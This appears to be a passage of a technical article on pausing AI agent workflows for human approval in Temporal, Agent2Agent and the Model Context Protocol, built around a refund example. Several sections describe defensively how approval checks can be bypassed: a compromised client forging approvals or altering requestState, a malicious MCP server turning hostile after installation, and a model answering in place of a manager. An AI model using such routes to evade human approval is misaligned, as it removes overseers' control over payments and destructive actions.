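Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning it requests the same operations in the same order whenever it receives the same input. Temporal gives the example of a workflow that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. In the first execution the number is 84, so the worker starts a timer. During replay the number is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the next activity. The history has a timer at that point, so the replay can't continue.

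Model calls are also unpredictable. Suppose the refund workflow calls the model directly. On Friday the model proposes $1,800, so the workflow emails the manager. During a replay on Monday, the model might propose $450, which needs no approval, and the code would request a payment where the history has an email. If the developer puts the model call in an activity, Temporal records the $1,800 in the history and uses that amount in every replay.

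Reading the clock causes the same problem. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide published by Temporal, tells developers to get times and random numbers from Temporal's own functions, which are safe to replay, and to put database queries and network calls in activities.

The technique is older than AI agents. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) is a toolkit for programs that send questions to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. The programmer marks each costly operation with the word `once`. TurKit stores the operation's result in a database and returns it on later runs. If a worker hasn't answered yet, the program deliberately crashes, and TurKit later reruns it from the beginning.

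Across 20 experiments, the researchers paid $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work. Their largest script posted 956 tasks and took 10.6 seconds to rerun, whereas people usually took minutes to answer. Users knew that TurKit would rerun their scripts, but it was not obvious to them that the scripts had to be deterministic. The researchers therefore changed the random-number function so that it gave the same numbers each time.

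They also noted that a program with an endless loop would eventually have too much to replay. Temporal has the same problem and limits a history to 51,200 events or 50 MB. Phillip estimates that one approval with reminders and an escalation takes 40 to 80 events, so the refund is far below the limit. An agent that works for months can use Continue-as-New, which carries the state into a new run with an empty history.

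### The refund, event by event

The approval page tells the workflow about the manager's decision by sending a signal, which is a message to a run that is already in progress. A shortened version of the workflow looks like this:

```python
proposal = await run_activity(propose_refund, complaint)
if proposal.amount > 500:
    await run_activity(email_manager, proposal)
    try:
        await wait_condition(lambda: self.decision is not None,
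                             timeout=timedelta(days=3))
    except asyncio.TimeoutError:
        return "no answer"
    if self.decision != "APPROVED":
        return "refused"
await run_activity(pay_refund, proposal)
```

A separate function receives the signal and stores the answer in `self.decision`. Suppose the worker crashes over the weekend:

| Time | What happens | Main events added to the history |
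|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | The complaint starts the run | Run started, with the complaint as input |
| Friday, 16:00 | The model proposes $1,800 | Activity scheduled, started and completed, with the proposal |
| Friday, 16:01 | An activity emails the manager | Activity scheduled, started and completed |
| Friday, 16:01 | The workflow begins to wait | Timer started, for three days |
| Saturday | The worker crashes | None |
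| Monday, 9:00 | The manager approves | Signal received, with the decision |
| Monday, 9:00 | A new worker replays the run | None for the steps already completed |
| Monday, 9:00 | The payment runs | Activity scheduled, started and completed |

The crash on Saturday does no harm because the worker had already returned its task to the server when the workflow began to wait. The wait used no computing time. The server holds the timer, which would still have ended on Monday at 16:01 even if every worker had been down all weekend.

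When the signal arrives, the server gives a worker a new task. The worker starts the function from the top, reads the $1,800 figure from the history and finds that the email has already gone out, so the manager doesn't get a second one. It then reaches the wait, where the stored signal supplies the approval. The history has no event for the payment, so the worker asks the server to schedule the payment.

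A worker can also crash while running workflow code. According to Temporal's *Detecting Workflow failures*, the server allows the task ten seconds by default, after which another worker can recover the run.

### Refusals, missing answers and late answers

The workflow waits for any decision, so a refusal ends the wait just as an approval does. If the developer left out the line that compares the decision with "APPROVED", the shop would pay the refund even if the manager rejected it.

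If nobody answers, the timer ends the wait. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample in which a model proposes an action such as deleting test data, the workflow stops waiting after five minutes by default and doesn't carry out the action. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* adds escalation. After the first deadline, an activity emails a manager, and the workflow rejects the request if nobody answers within another 24 hours.

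The escalation sample accepts a decision from anyone during the second wait. If the first reviewer answers late, the result still includes the note "(escalated)", even though the person who received the escalation did nothing. Another sample requires approvals at three levels but checks only the level written in each signal, so one employee could send all three. A shop that requires two different managers to approve large refunds has to compare the approvers' identities in its own code.

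An answer can also arrive just after the deadline. Temporal processes events one at a time, so either the timer or the signal ends the wait, but not both. If the timer comes first in the history, the wait ends without an answer. A manager who clicks "approve" a minute late may see that the server accepted the signal, even though the workflow is already sending the customer a message that there will be no refund.

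### Signals and updates

The sender of a signal learns only that the server received it. An update is a message whose sender waits for the workflow's response. A developer can attach a validator, a function that accepts or rejects the update before Temporal writes it to the history.

| | Signal | Update |
|---|---|---|
| When the sender gets a reply | When the server receives the message | When a worker accepts or rejects it, or when the handler finishes |
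| If no worker is running | The server stores the message for later | The sender has to wait |
| Refusal before it enters the history | Not possible | Possible with a validator |
| Repeated delivery | The developer's code must detect it | The server detects a repeated update identifier within one run |

Suppose the agent proposes a $1,200 payment as request 17, then finds a delivery charge and replaces the proposal with one for $1,800 as request 18. The manager still has the page for request 17 open and clicks "approve". If the workflow checks only that an approval arrived, it pays $1,800 even though the manager approved $1,200.

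Temporal's sample agent prevents this by including a request identifier in the signal. The workflow uses the decision only if that identifier matches the pending request's. But the manager doesn't find out that the workflow ignored the answer. With an update, the validator can reject the answer to request 17 and the page can show an error, so the manager knows to look at the new amount.

The same check handles two managers answering one request. Their clicks normally produce different update identifiers, so the server doesn't treat the second as a repeat, but the validator can reject it if the workflow cleared the pending request after the first answer. All this depends on the developer creating a new request identifier whenever the amount changes.

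According to Temporal's *Workflow message passing*, validators can't run activities, so they can't check the staff directory to see whether the sender is a manager. The shop can check this before it sends the update or in the handler that runs after acceptance. If the handler refuses the decision, the history still shows that the workflow accepted the update, which an auditor could misread as an approval.

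By contrast, Temporal does not record an update in the history if the validator rejects it, so the approval page has to log these attempts if the shop wants to know how often managers try to approve outdated requests. Temporal's *Handling Signals, Queries, & Updates* explains that the server's check for repeated identifiers resets after Continue-as-New, so a workflow that uses Continue-as-New has to pass a list of the updates it has already processed to the next run.

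### Deadlines inside other deadlines

The refund workflow waits between two activities. Some agents instead wait inside the activity that performs the action. For example, in a sample email assistant on GitHub built for Temporal, the email tool starts, asks a person for approval and sends the message once the answer arrives.

The sample gives the person 23 hours to answer and the activity 24 hours to finish. If the person had 24 hours or more, the activity could expire while the workflow still held an open request, and the workflow would then block every later turn of the conversation indefinitely. With 23 hours, the request expires first and the tool has an hour left to report that nobody answered.

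The sample also turns off retries for the email tool. Otherwise, a failure just after the email went out would make Temporal run the whole activity again, which would ask for a second approval and might send a second email.

A time limit on the entire run can cause similar trouble. Temporal sets none by default and recommends timers instead. Suppose the shop gives the manager three days and the regional manager one more, but also limits the run to three days. The server would end the run just as the escalation was due, and the workflow would have no chance to write to the customer. The run limit must be longer than four days to leave time for the payment.

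### When a payment runs twice

LangGraph can repeat a payment if the process crashes before saving the checkpoint, and Temporal can repeat one for a similar reason. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, if a worker finishes an activity but crashes before reporting it, Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that it will observe one completion of an activity with retries, but the code may have run several times. AWS says steps in its own durable-execution software can also run more than once by default.

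The payment therefore still needs an idempotency key. Temporal suggests combining the run and activity identifiers, because they stay the same when an activity is retried. But if the shop has configured Temporal to retry the entire workflow after a failure, the new attempt has a new run identifier and so a new key. Temporal's *Idempotent distributed transactions* instead derives the key from the workflow identifier and a fixed step name, so the key stays the same when the whole workflow is retried. A workflow that makes two legitimate refunds needs a different step name for each.

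By default, Temporal retries a failed activity forever. Because Stripe's idempotency keys can expire after 24 hours, a payment activity that is still retrying on the second day could pay the customer again. The shop can prevent this by limiting the activity's total time, including retries, to less than 24 hours. If the activity reaches that limit, an employee checks with Stripe whether the customer has the money.

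### Code and facts that change during the wait

The longer a run waits, the more likely the shop is to change the workflow's code in the meantime. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check before the manager's email and deploys it on Saturday. When the manager approves on Monday, the replay reaches the fraud check where the history has an email. LangGraph would continue with the new code, but Temporal detects the mismatch and doesn't let the run proceed. It keeps retrying the replay without marking the run as failed, so the refund stays approved but unpaid until a developer repairs the code.

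Developers used to handle this with patches, code branches that keep the old behaviour for old runs. *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* (Chavis, 2026) describes how patches accumulate when workflows last for weeks or years. Developers can now pin each run to the code version it started on. The shop then has to keep old workers running until the last pending refund is finished. A pinned run also keeps the old rules, so Friday's refund would never go through the new fraud check.

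For agents that wait for weeks, Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning each run and moving to the new version at the next Continue-as-New. Temporal still labels this upgrade option experimental.

Outside facts can also change, and replay doesn't detect that. If the agent looked up the order on Friday and another employee refunded the customer by phone on Saturday, the replay on Monday returns Friday's result. Replay has to reuse the recorded result because Temporal couldn't rebuild the run from results that kept changing. As in LangGraph, the workflow has to look up the order again after the approval, which in Temporal means using a separate activity. Another employee could still refund the customer between that lookup and the payment, and only a check at the moment of payment can catch that.

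The approval deadline limits only how long the manager may take to decide, so it doesn't solve this. If the manager approves on Monday and the payment service is down until Thursday, the workflow could pay on a three-day-old decision. A time limit on the payment activity covers this case too, if the workflow asks for a new approval when the limit passes.

### What the history proves about the decision

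The history is a more complete approval record than Cloudflare's sample table. It contains the model's proposal and the data passed to the email activity, so an auditor can see that the request was for $1,800. In the approval pattern, the signal adds the reviewer's name, the decision, any comments and a timestamp.

The program that sends the signal fills in those fields, so the shop again has to take the name from the manager's login. Temporal advises developers to check a reviewer's permissions before accepting an approval, but its basic sample doesn't.

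None of the fields records what the reviewer saw. The email activity may have received the photograph of the broken coffee machine while the approval page showed only an amount and two buttons. The shop would have to save the page's contents with the decision, and even that wouldn't show whether the manager had looked at the photograph.

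## Agent2Agent: pausing a task that passes through several agents

In the LangGraph and Temporal examples, the shop runs the agent and writes the code that contacts the manager. A shop may instead leave payments to a payment company's agent, and that agent can't reach the shop's managers. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for delegating work between agents from different makers. Under A2A, an agent that lacks permission for a step can pause its task and send a request for permission back to whoever assigned the work.

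Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes it as the first stable version. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* counts the protocol's supporters but doesn't show how many companies use it to pause tasks.

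### Clients, servers and tasks

An A2A server is an agent that accepts work over the network. A client is the application or agent that sends the work. One agent can be both:

```
support application --task A--> orchestrator --task B--> payment agent
```

Here the shop's support application passes the customer's complaint to the orchestrator, which asks the payment company's agent for the refund. The orchestrator is a server to the application and a client to the payment agent.

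The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as one communication between client and server, which can contain text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own state and a unique identifier, which the server creates. A context groups related tasks and messages, such as all those about a broken coffee machine.

The orchestrator can't see the payment agent's tools, memory or reasoning. It has only the payment agent's reports about task B and that agent's published agent card, which describes its skills and login requirements.

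| Group | State | In task B |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted | The payment agent has acknowledged the request |
| Active | Working | The payment agent is processing the refund |
| Interrupted | Input-required | The payment agent needs information |
| Interrupted | Auth-required | The payment agent needs a login or permission |
| Terminal | Completed | The task finished successfully |
| Terminal | Failed | The task ended with an error |
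| Terminal | Cancelled | The task stopped early, for instance because the orchestrator withdrew it |
| Terminal | Rejected | The payment agent declined the task |
| None | Unspecified | The state is unknown |

An agent can reject a task after starting work on it, so if the manager refuses the refund, task B might end as "rejected" even though task A ends as "completed".

### A question and its answer

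Suppose the customer paid for the coffee machine with two cards. The payment agent changes task B to input-required and attaches a question:

```json
{
  "id": "task-B",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "parts": [{"text": "Which of the two cards should receive the refund?"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The orchestrator sends its answer to the same task identifier:

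```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "taskId": "task-B",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "The card ending in 4417."}]
  }
}
```

The payment agent can then continue task B. If the orchestrator sent the answer with only the context identifier, the payment agent could treat the answer as a new task and leave task B waiting.

The orchestrator has no task identifier until the server replies to the request that starts the task. If the connection breaks before then, the orchestrator may send the refund request again. The A2A Project lets servers use the message identifier to detect a repeat but doesn't require them to. A payment agent that doesn't check for repeats could create two tasks for the same $1,800 refund.

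### How a client learns of a pause

By default, the call that sends a message stays open until the task ends or enters an interrupted state, so the orchestrator may learn of the pause from the reply to its original request. Ghumare warns that this default can cause timeouts when work takes a long time. The client can ask for an immediate reply instead and follow the task in one of three ways:

| Method | How it works | Risk in the refund |
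|---|---|---|
| Polling | The client requests the task's state at intervals | The approval request waits until the next check |
| Streaming | The server sends changes over an open connection | The client misses messages if the connection breaks |
| Webhook | The server sends changes to a web address that the client has registered | The client receives a notice twice, or never |

When a client resubscribes to the task after a broken connection, the server first sends the task's current state. The orchestrator would then have task B's waiting status, but it might miss some messages sent during the break. The A2A Project tells developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information, and which messages stay in the task's history depends on the server. The explanation of an approval request is itself a message, so the shop should save its own copy if it wants a record of what the manager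 was answering.

With webhooks, the server chooses when to send a notice. According to *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, a guide to the protocol, it typically does so when a task ends or needs input or authorization. The server must try to deliver each notice at least once but may give up after repeated failures. The client may also receive duplicates, so it has to recognise notices it has already handled. Occasional polling would reveal a change whose notice never arrived.

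Version 1.0 also lets a client list tasks by state, so the support application could fetch every task in the auth-required state. The server returns the most recently updated tasks first, at most 100 per page, so the refund that has waited longest comes last. A manager can't claim a task from this list, as they could from a process engine's worklist, because A2A tasks have no field for an owner.

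All three methods work only if the server still has the task. Ghumare notes that the server in A2A's Python library keeps tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them, just as it erases LangGraph's in-memory checkpoints. Developers who switch to a database need to store the webhook registrations there too. Otherwise the task survives a restart, but the server has no record of where to send notifications.

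### Pausing for authorization

The definition of auth-required mentions only authentication, but section 7.6 of the specification uses the state more broadly. Its examples are an agent that needs an access token for another system and an agent that needs a person's approval before a destructive action. The section calls the resulting permission a "credential" in both cases. A request for the manager's approval can therefore appear as auth-required, although developers can also use input-required for it.

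The A2A Project's guide to the life of a task listed auth-required before version 1.0 of the protocol. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, nevertheless describes this kind of pause as new in 1.0.

When a task is interrupted as input-required, the client answers with a message. When it is interrupted as auth-required, the client can use a message to negotiate, correct or reject the request, but the permission itself normally reaches the agent outside A2A. For example, the manager might log in to a page run by the payment company and approve the refund there. Two companies can agree to send permissions through A2A instead.

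The A2A Project prefers sending credentials outside A2A because every agent that passes on a credential may be able to read it. If an employee's login for the payment service went through the orchestrator, the orchestrator could use it for other payments. For companies that do send credentials through A2A, the project recommends making each one usable only by the agent that requested it and encrypting any sensitive contents.

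### The refund moves up the chain

When the payment agent pauses task B, the orchestrator may not be able to grant the permission itself. In that case, it can contact a person, another agent or a service, or it can move its own task to auth-required and pass the request to its client. That client can do the same if it is also an agent working on a task.

| Event | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| The application passes on the complaint | Working | Not yet created |
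| The orchestrator requests a refund of $1,800 | Working | Working |
| The payment agent finds that it needs approval | Working | Auth-required |
| The orchestrator passes the request to the application | Auth-required | Auth-required |
| The manager approves, and the payment agent receives the permission | Auth-required | Working |
| The payment goes out | Auth-required | Completed |
| The orchestrator learns of the payment and writes to the customer | Working, then completed | Completed |

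The payment agent may continue as soon as it receives the permission, without waiting for a message from the orchestrator, so task A can still appear to be waiting for a short time after the customer has the money. If the orchestrator has stopped following task B, task A could stay in auth-required indefinitely, and the application might keep reminding managers about a refund that the payment agent has already paid. The A2A Project therefore advises clients to keep following a task after it pauses.

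The approval request goes back up the chain to whoever started the work, who may not be the right person to approve it. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why a shop's checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent requests approval to restart a payment service, and the request returns to the engineer, who can judge it against the original instruction. But a customer started the refund, so the shop has to program the support application to send the request to a manager instead, as it would with Amazon's confirmation feature.

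Deadlines can also conflict. A task's status has a state, an optional message and a timestamp, but no field for when the request expires. The payment company might end task B as "failed" after 24 hours while task A still shows a pending request. If the manager approves on Monday, the orchestrator can't restart task B and has to start a new task, which may need another approval.

### Can anyone tell that a person answered?

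The payment agent can't tell from the protocol alone whether a person wrote the answer. No standard message field records this, and every message from a client has the role `ROLE_USER`, even though the client can be an application or an agent. The definition of input-required refers to "user input", but the orchestrator could generate that input with a language model.

A server must authenticate each request, and AGNTCY notes that it must also check whether the sender may access the task. These checks stop a stranger who has task B's identifier from answering for the shop. LangGraph, by contrast, leaves the access check to the developer. In Agent2Agent, the login shows the payment agent that the orchestrator sent the answer, but not whether a manager was involved.

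The orchestrator has the same difficulty when someone grants the permission outside A2A. It detects task B's change from auth-required to working, but may not receive the time when the permission arrived. A client may also ask another agent to fulfil the request, so a chain can comply with the protocol without any person making a decision.

Client software makes it easy to substitute a model for the person answering. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the agent-building library AG2, explains that when a server needs input, the client calls a function supplied by the developer and returns its result. In the example, the function waits for someone to type an answer. A developer could replace it with a model call, and the server would receive an ordinary reply.

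AG2's client instead raises an error for auth-required, and the developer has to apply the credentials and retry. The documentation lists this error alongside those for failed, rejected and cancelled tasks. A program that handled all four the same way would abandon a refund that was only waiting for a manager.

To show that a manager approved, the payment agent needs evidence from a system where the manager logged in. The two companies have to agree on what that evidence looks like.

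### What the approval covers

The released specification explains how to request a permission but not what the permission allows. Its chapter on in-task authorization ends with section 7.6.3. A further section, 7.6.4, which AGNTCY quotes as a working draft, addresses this gap. Under the draft, agents must not treat the change to auth-required "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation". Ghumare presents the same rule as part of the specification, without mentioning that it is a draft.

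| Question about the permission | Released text | Working draft of 7.6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | The server applies its own rules | The agent's developers, the issuer or an extension must define it |
| How long does it last, and how can someone revoke it? | No common rule | A2A does not define either |
| Does it cover later messages in the same task? | No common rule | Not unless the developers, the issuer or an extension provide for it |
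| Which operation does it authorize? | No standard field | Developers who require permission for specific operations must define how to identify and check them |

These gaps affect ordinary refunds. Suppose the manager approves $1,800 and the customer then asks for another $300 because the grinder is broken too. If the orchestrator sends the new request within task B, a payment agent that treats the approval as covering the whole task would pay $2,100 in total. The draft rule would allow this only if the agent's developers, the issuer or an extension had defined the approval that broadly. The shop would have to check the payment company's rules before relying on them.

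If the manager approves and then notices a mistake, A2A has no standard message for withdrawing the approval. The orchestrator can ask the server to cancel task B, but the request may fail, and the payment may already have gone out.

The missing operation field makes automatic checks harder. The payment agent's card may list a "refund" skill and the login permissions it needs, but a request doesn't specify which skill the client wants, so the payment agent has to infer it from the message. A separate program that enforces the $500 limit would have to interpret the same text, and it might miss a refund if the orchestrator wrote "return the customer's money". The two companies could agree to send the action and amount as structured data, but another payment company might expect a different format.

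### Why leave this to developers?

AGNTCY calls the omission deliberate. The A2A Project treats agents as ordinary business applications that use existing web security standards, and it lets each server apply its own authorization rules. One good reason for this is that a payment company and a hospital already have different rules about who may approve what, and a definition broad enough for both might be too general to be useful. Servers also keep their tools hidden, so a client couldn't reliably specify which of the server's operations an approval covers.

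This problem mainly affects work between companies. A company that runs every agent in the chain can choose one format for approvals and change it when necessary. If it uses agents from five suppliers, it may have to agree with each one on what an approval covers and how long it lasts. AGNTCY argues for defining these terms once, in public. Its proposal would create a use for its own identity software, but the problem exists whichever software a company chooses.

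### Permissions bound to one task

AGNTCY proposes a signed permission that names the agent, the A2A task, the allowed actions and the affected resources. It would also limit further delegation and expire after a short time. The agent would have to prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so another agent couldn't use a stolen copy of the permission. The service that carries out the action would check all of this before proceeding.

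For the refund, such a permission would name task B, because the payment agent makes the payment in that task. The request that the manager sees belongs to task A, so the system issuing the permission would also need task B's identifier. The permission in AGNTCY's illustration authorizes a restart of one named service, so it needs no amount. A refund permission must include the $1,800, or the agent could use it for a larger payment on the same order.

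The proposal also makes up for the missing operation field with an extension to A2A, in which the client would state the skill, actions and resources it expects the task to involve. The payment agent could then refuse a request outside its rules before starting work. AGNTCY requires that this statement only narrow what the client is already allowed to do. Otherwise an orchestrator could give itself permission to issue a refund by claiming to have that permission.

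AGNTCY's software can already hold a call to a named tool until a person approves it on a registered device. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent it is calling and the tool, but a manager deciding on a refund would also need the amount and the order. This approval has a short time limit, and AGNTCY still has to connect it to A2A's longer pauses. The extension and the signed permission are also unfinished. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an optional extension with a similar state called `input_required`, so one approval might appear under different names as it moves through a chain of agents.

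Other developers are working on the evidence that an agent presents. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is still experimental. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) explains how agents could use verifiable credentials, signed claims that independent organisations can issue about an agent's qualifications or regulatory status. A credential certifying the payment agent wouldn't show that a manager approved this refund, so the shop would need separate evidence of the approval.

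In a draft published through the internet standards body IETF (2026), the process starts instead with the service that the action would affect, which requires authorization for the transaction. An authorization server obtains any approval the organisation needs before it issues an access token. If the payment service worked this way, an orchestrator that failed to ask the manager couldn't complete the refund, because the service would reject it without a token.

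## Model Context Protocol: a tool that stops to ask the user

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools, such as a function that issues refunds, without delegating the work to another agent. A tool can stop partway through a call to ask the user something. Since the version of 28 July 2026, the tool ends the call instead of waiting for the answer, and the agent's software calls it again with the answer attached. The developer therefore has to make sure that the second call doesn't repeat a payment made by the first.

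Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer libraries. This figure shows how widely developers use the protocol, but not how many tools ask the user questions.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an application that calls them for the model. Suppose the shop's customer-support application contains a client, and the shop also runs a server with an `issue_refund` tool.

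### Forms and web pages

Elicitation is MCP's term for a tool's request for information from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of the fields it needs, and the client can turn them into a form. The fields hold text, numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a list. The client returns one of three actions:

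| Action | What the user did | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submitted the form | The manager answered, but the answer may be no |
| Decline | Refused the request | The manager clicked "decline" |
| Cancel | Closed the form without choosing | Nobody decided, and the server can ask again later |

If the form has a yes-or-no field named "approve", a manager who selects "no" and submits the form sends the action "accept" with the value `false`. A server that checks only the action would pay the refund. Developers can also set default values, which clients should pre-fill. With a default of "yes", the manager could approve the $1,800 refund without touching the field.

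Form answers pass through the client, which might log them or pass them to the model. Servers must therefore not use form mode for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. They use URL mode for these instead, which MCP added in November 2025. The server sends a web address, and the client shows it in full, asks for consent and opens the page so that neither the client nor the model can see its contents. An employee could sign in to the payment service there without exposing the password to the support application. In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must check whether they finished signing in.

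A web address can also reach the wrong person. Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which Alice starts a sign-in and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob signs in to his own account, and the server attaches the resulting access to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server must check that the same person started the request and completed the sign-in.

This rule doesn't suit a refund that a customer starts and a manager approves, because the manager would fail the check. In form mode, the support application can show the question to a manager instead of the customer. As with Agent2Agent, the shop has to program this, and the reply to the server doesn't show who filled in the form.

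### The application's own permission prompt

An application can also ask the user for permission before it calls a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to see a call's inputs and deny the call before it runs, but leaves the design of the prompt to developers.

| | Permission prompt | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question | The application's developer | The server's developer |
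| When it appears | Before the server receives the call | After the server receives the call |
| Effect of a refusal | The application doesn't send the call | The server decides what to do next |

For a single refund, the application might ask "Allow issue_refund?" and the server might then ask "Refund $1,800?" A yes to the first question allows the call but doesn't approve the amount, and the call the server receives doesn't indicate whether anyone saw the first prompt.

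The shop needs the permission prompt because a malicious server wouldn't request approval before doing harm. The client must also treat a server's descriptions of its tools, such as a label marking a tool as harmless, as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

A user's approval of a server can also become outdated. An approved server can often gain new abilities or data access without asking the user again, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. In a demonstration involving WhatsApp messages, researchers built a server that gave a harmless instruction when installed and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

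### From an open connection to a repeated call

Before July 2026, a server asked the user a question by sending the client a request over an open connection. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that many servers kept the tool's function paused in one process's memory while they waited. The answer had to reach that process, and a restart or dropped connection could lose the paused function.

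Under the new rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the call by returning `input_required` with its questions. The client collects the answers and repeats the original call with the answers included:

```
client --- issue_refund, $1,800 ------------------> server
client <-- input_required, question, state -------- server
              (the manager decides)
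client --- issue_refund, $1,800, answer, state ---> server
client <-- result --------------------------------- server
```

The client and server don't have to keep a connection open while the manager decides. The second call can contain everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can handle it.

This helps companies that run many interchangeable copies of a server. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the database company Supabase says elicitation had been hard to support because its server keeps no sessions. It wants to use the new method to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

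### The refund as two calls

The support application first calls the tool:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"request": "R-17", "order": "5521", "amount": 1800}
  }
}
```

The server finds that the amount is above $500 and returns a question:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
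      "approval": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund $1,800 for order 5521?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"approve": {"type": "boolean"}},
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k9Qx..."
  }
}
```

`inputRequests` holds the questions, each under a key that the server chose, here "approval". `requestState` holds whatever the server needs to continue. Only the server reads it, and the client must send it back unchanged.

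After the manager approves, the application repeats the call:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"request": "R-17", "order": "5521", "amount": 1800},
    "inputResponses": {
      "approval": {"action": "accept", "content": {"approve": true}}
    },
    "requestState": "k9Qx..."
  }
}
```

The server matches the answer to the question by key, makes the payment and returns a result marked `complete`. If an answer is missing, the server should ask again instead of returning an error. The client in Model Context Protocol's Python library repeats calls automatically but gives up after ten rounds by default, according to the library's documentation, *Multi-round-trip requests*.

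### Why the server can't trust requestState

The client holds `requestState` between the two calls, so a malicious or compromised client could change it. If the server stored "approval needed: yes" there as plain text, the client could change "yes" to "no", and the server would pay without approval. Under Model Context Protocol, servers are therefore supposed to treat the returned state as if an attacker had written it, and to protect it if it affects permissions or other decisions.

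| Protection | How it works | What it prevents in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The server adds a cryptographic code that only it can produce | The client changes the saved state |
| Expiry | The server rejects the state after a set time | Someone uses last month's state |
| Binding to a user | The state names the account that made the first call | Another account uses the state |
| Binding to a request | The state includes a fingerprint of the tool's inputs | The state from a $1,200 request releases $1,800 |

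These protections secure the state, but a compromised client can still return it unchanged and write `"approve": true` itself, without showing the manager anything. If the support application uses one account for every call, the account shows only that the application answered. If the manager's own account makes the second call, a server that binds the state to a user will reject it because a different account made the first. The server can get evidence that a manager approved by looking up the decision in the shop's approval system, as LangChain recommends for LangGraph.

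The main server class in Model Context Protocol's Python library applies all four protections by default, although user binding works only if the server can identify the user. The state expires after ten minutes, so a manager who takes longer has to start again unless the shop sets a longer limit. The library creates a new secret key each time the server process starts, so the server can't verify old states after a restart. The client then gets the same error as for an expired or altered state. A shop that runs several copies of the server, or wants pauses to survive restarts, has to supply a shared key.

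When the library manages a question itself, it also ties the answer to the question's exact wording. If the shop rewords the question during the wait, the server asks again. If the wording changes every time, as it may when the question shows a refund in euros at the current exchange rate, the server keeps asking until the client gives up.

Caldeira's demonstration applies the binding to a more destructive action. An agent asks to run a script that deletes old user records from a production database, and the server asks a person to confirm the deletion and identify the environment. The signed state contains the database's name, the script's name and the time, and expires after five minutes. It doesn't include the script's contents, so the check would still pass if someone edited the script during those five minutes. The demonstration only simulates the deletion, and it runs a single server,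 so it doesn't test whether a second copy of the server can take over.

### Making the repeated call safe

None of these protections makes the state single-use. If the client sends the second call twice within ten minutes, the state is intact and the user and inputs match both times, so the server may pay $3,600. This can happen by accident if the server pays the refund but loses its connection before the result reaches the client, and the client tries again. The server can't recognise the repeat from the message's `id` either, because the protocol requires a retry to have a new one.

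According to the Python documentation, the retry runs the original call again, so a tool that makes a payment before asking the user a question can make that payment twice, as a LangGraph node can.

In May 2026, before the revision, the NSA noted that MCP did not itself enforce idempotency and that developers might overlook it. MCP's July rules require the server to prevent reuse of any state that must work only once, but they don't provide a way to do this. The server would have to keep a list of used states, which would bring back some of the shared storage that the redesign was meant to avoid.

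Even that list doesn't rule out a duplicate refund. Suppose the payment goes out but the result never reaches the application. When the application tries again half an hour later, the state has expired, so it starts over. The server creates a new state, the manager approves again, and the shop pays a second time, even though neither state was used twice.

The server can prevent this by using the refund request number, R-17, as the idempotency key for the payment. The server also needs its own record that it has paid R-17, because payment services may delete old keys. The client must send the same number when it starts over. That number should come from the shop's records, because the check would fail if the model made up a new one.

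### Tasks for long work

The optional Tasks extension covers tools that may take hours to finish or need an answer partway through. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can respond to a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then checks the task's state at intervals with `tasks/get`. The server decides whether to create a task, but can do so only for clients that support the extension.

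| State | Meaning | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the call | The tool checks the order |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer | The refund waits for the manager |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result, which may be an error | The payment went out, or the payment service refused it |
| `failed` | A protocol-level error ended the call | The server had an internal fault |
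| `cancelled` | The call ended before completion | The customer withdrew the complaint |

When a task needs input, the reply to `tasks/get` contains the open questions, and the client sends the answers with `tasks/update`. An early draft used `tasks/get` for both. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that a repeated check could then have submitted the same answer twice. With separate requests, the client can safely check as often as needed.

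The server may acknowledge an answer before the task's state changes, so the next check can return the same question again. The client should therefore track which keys it has already handled, or the manager could see the $1,800 request twice.

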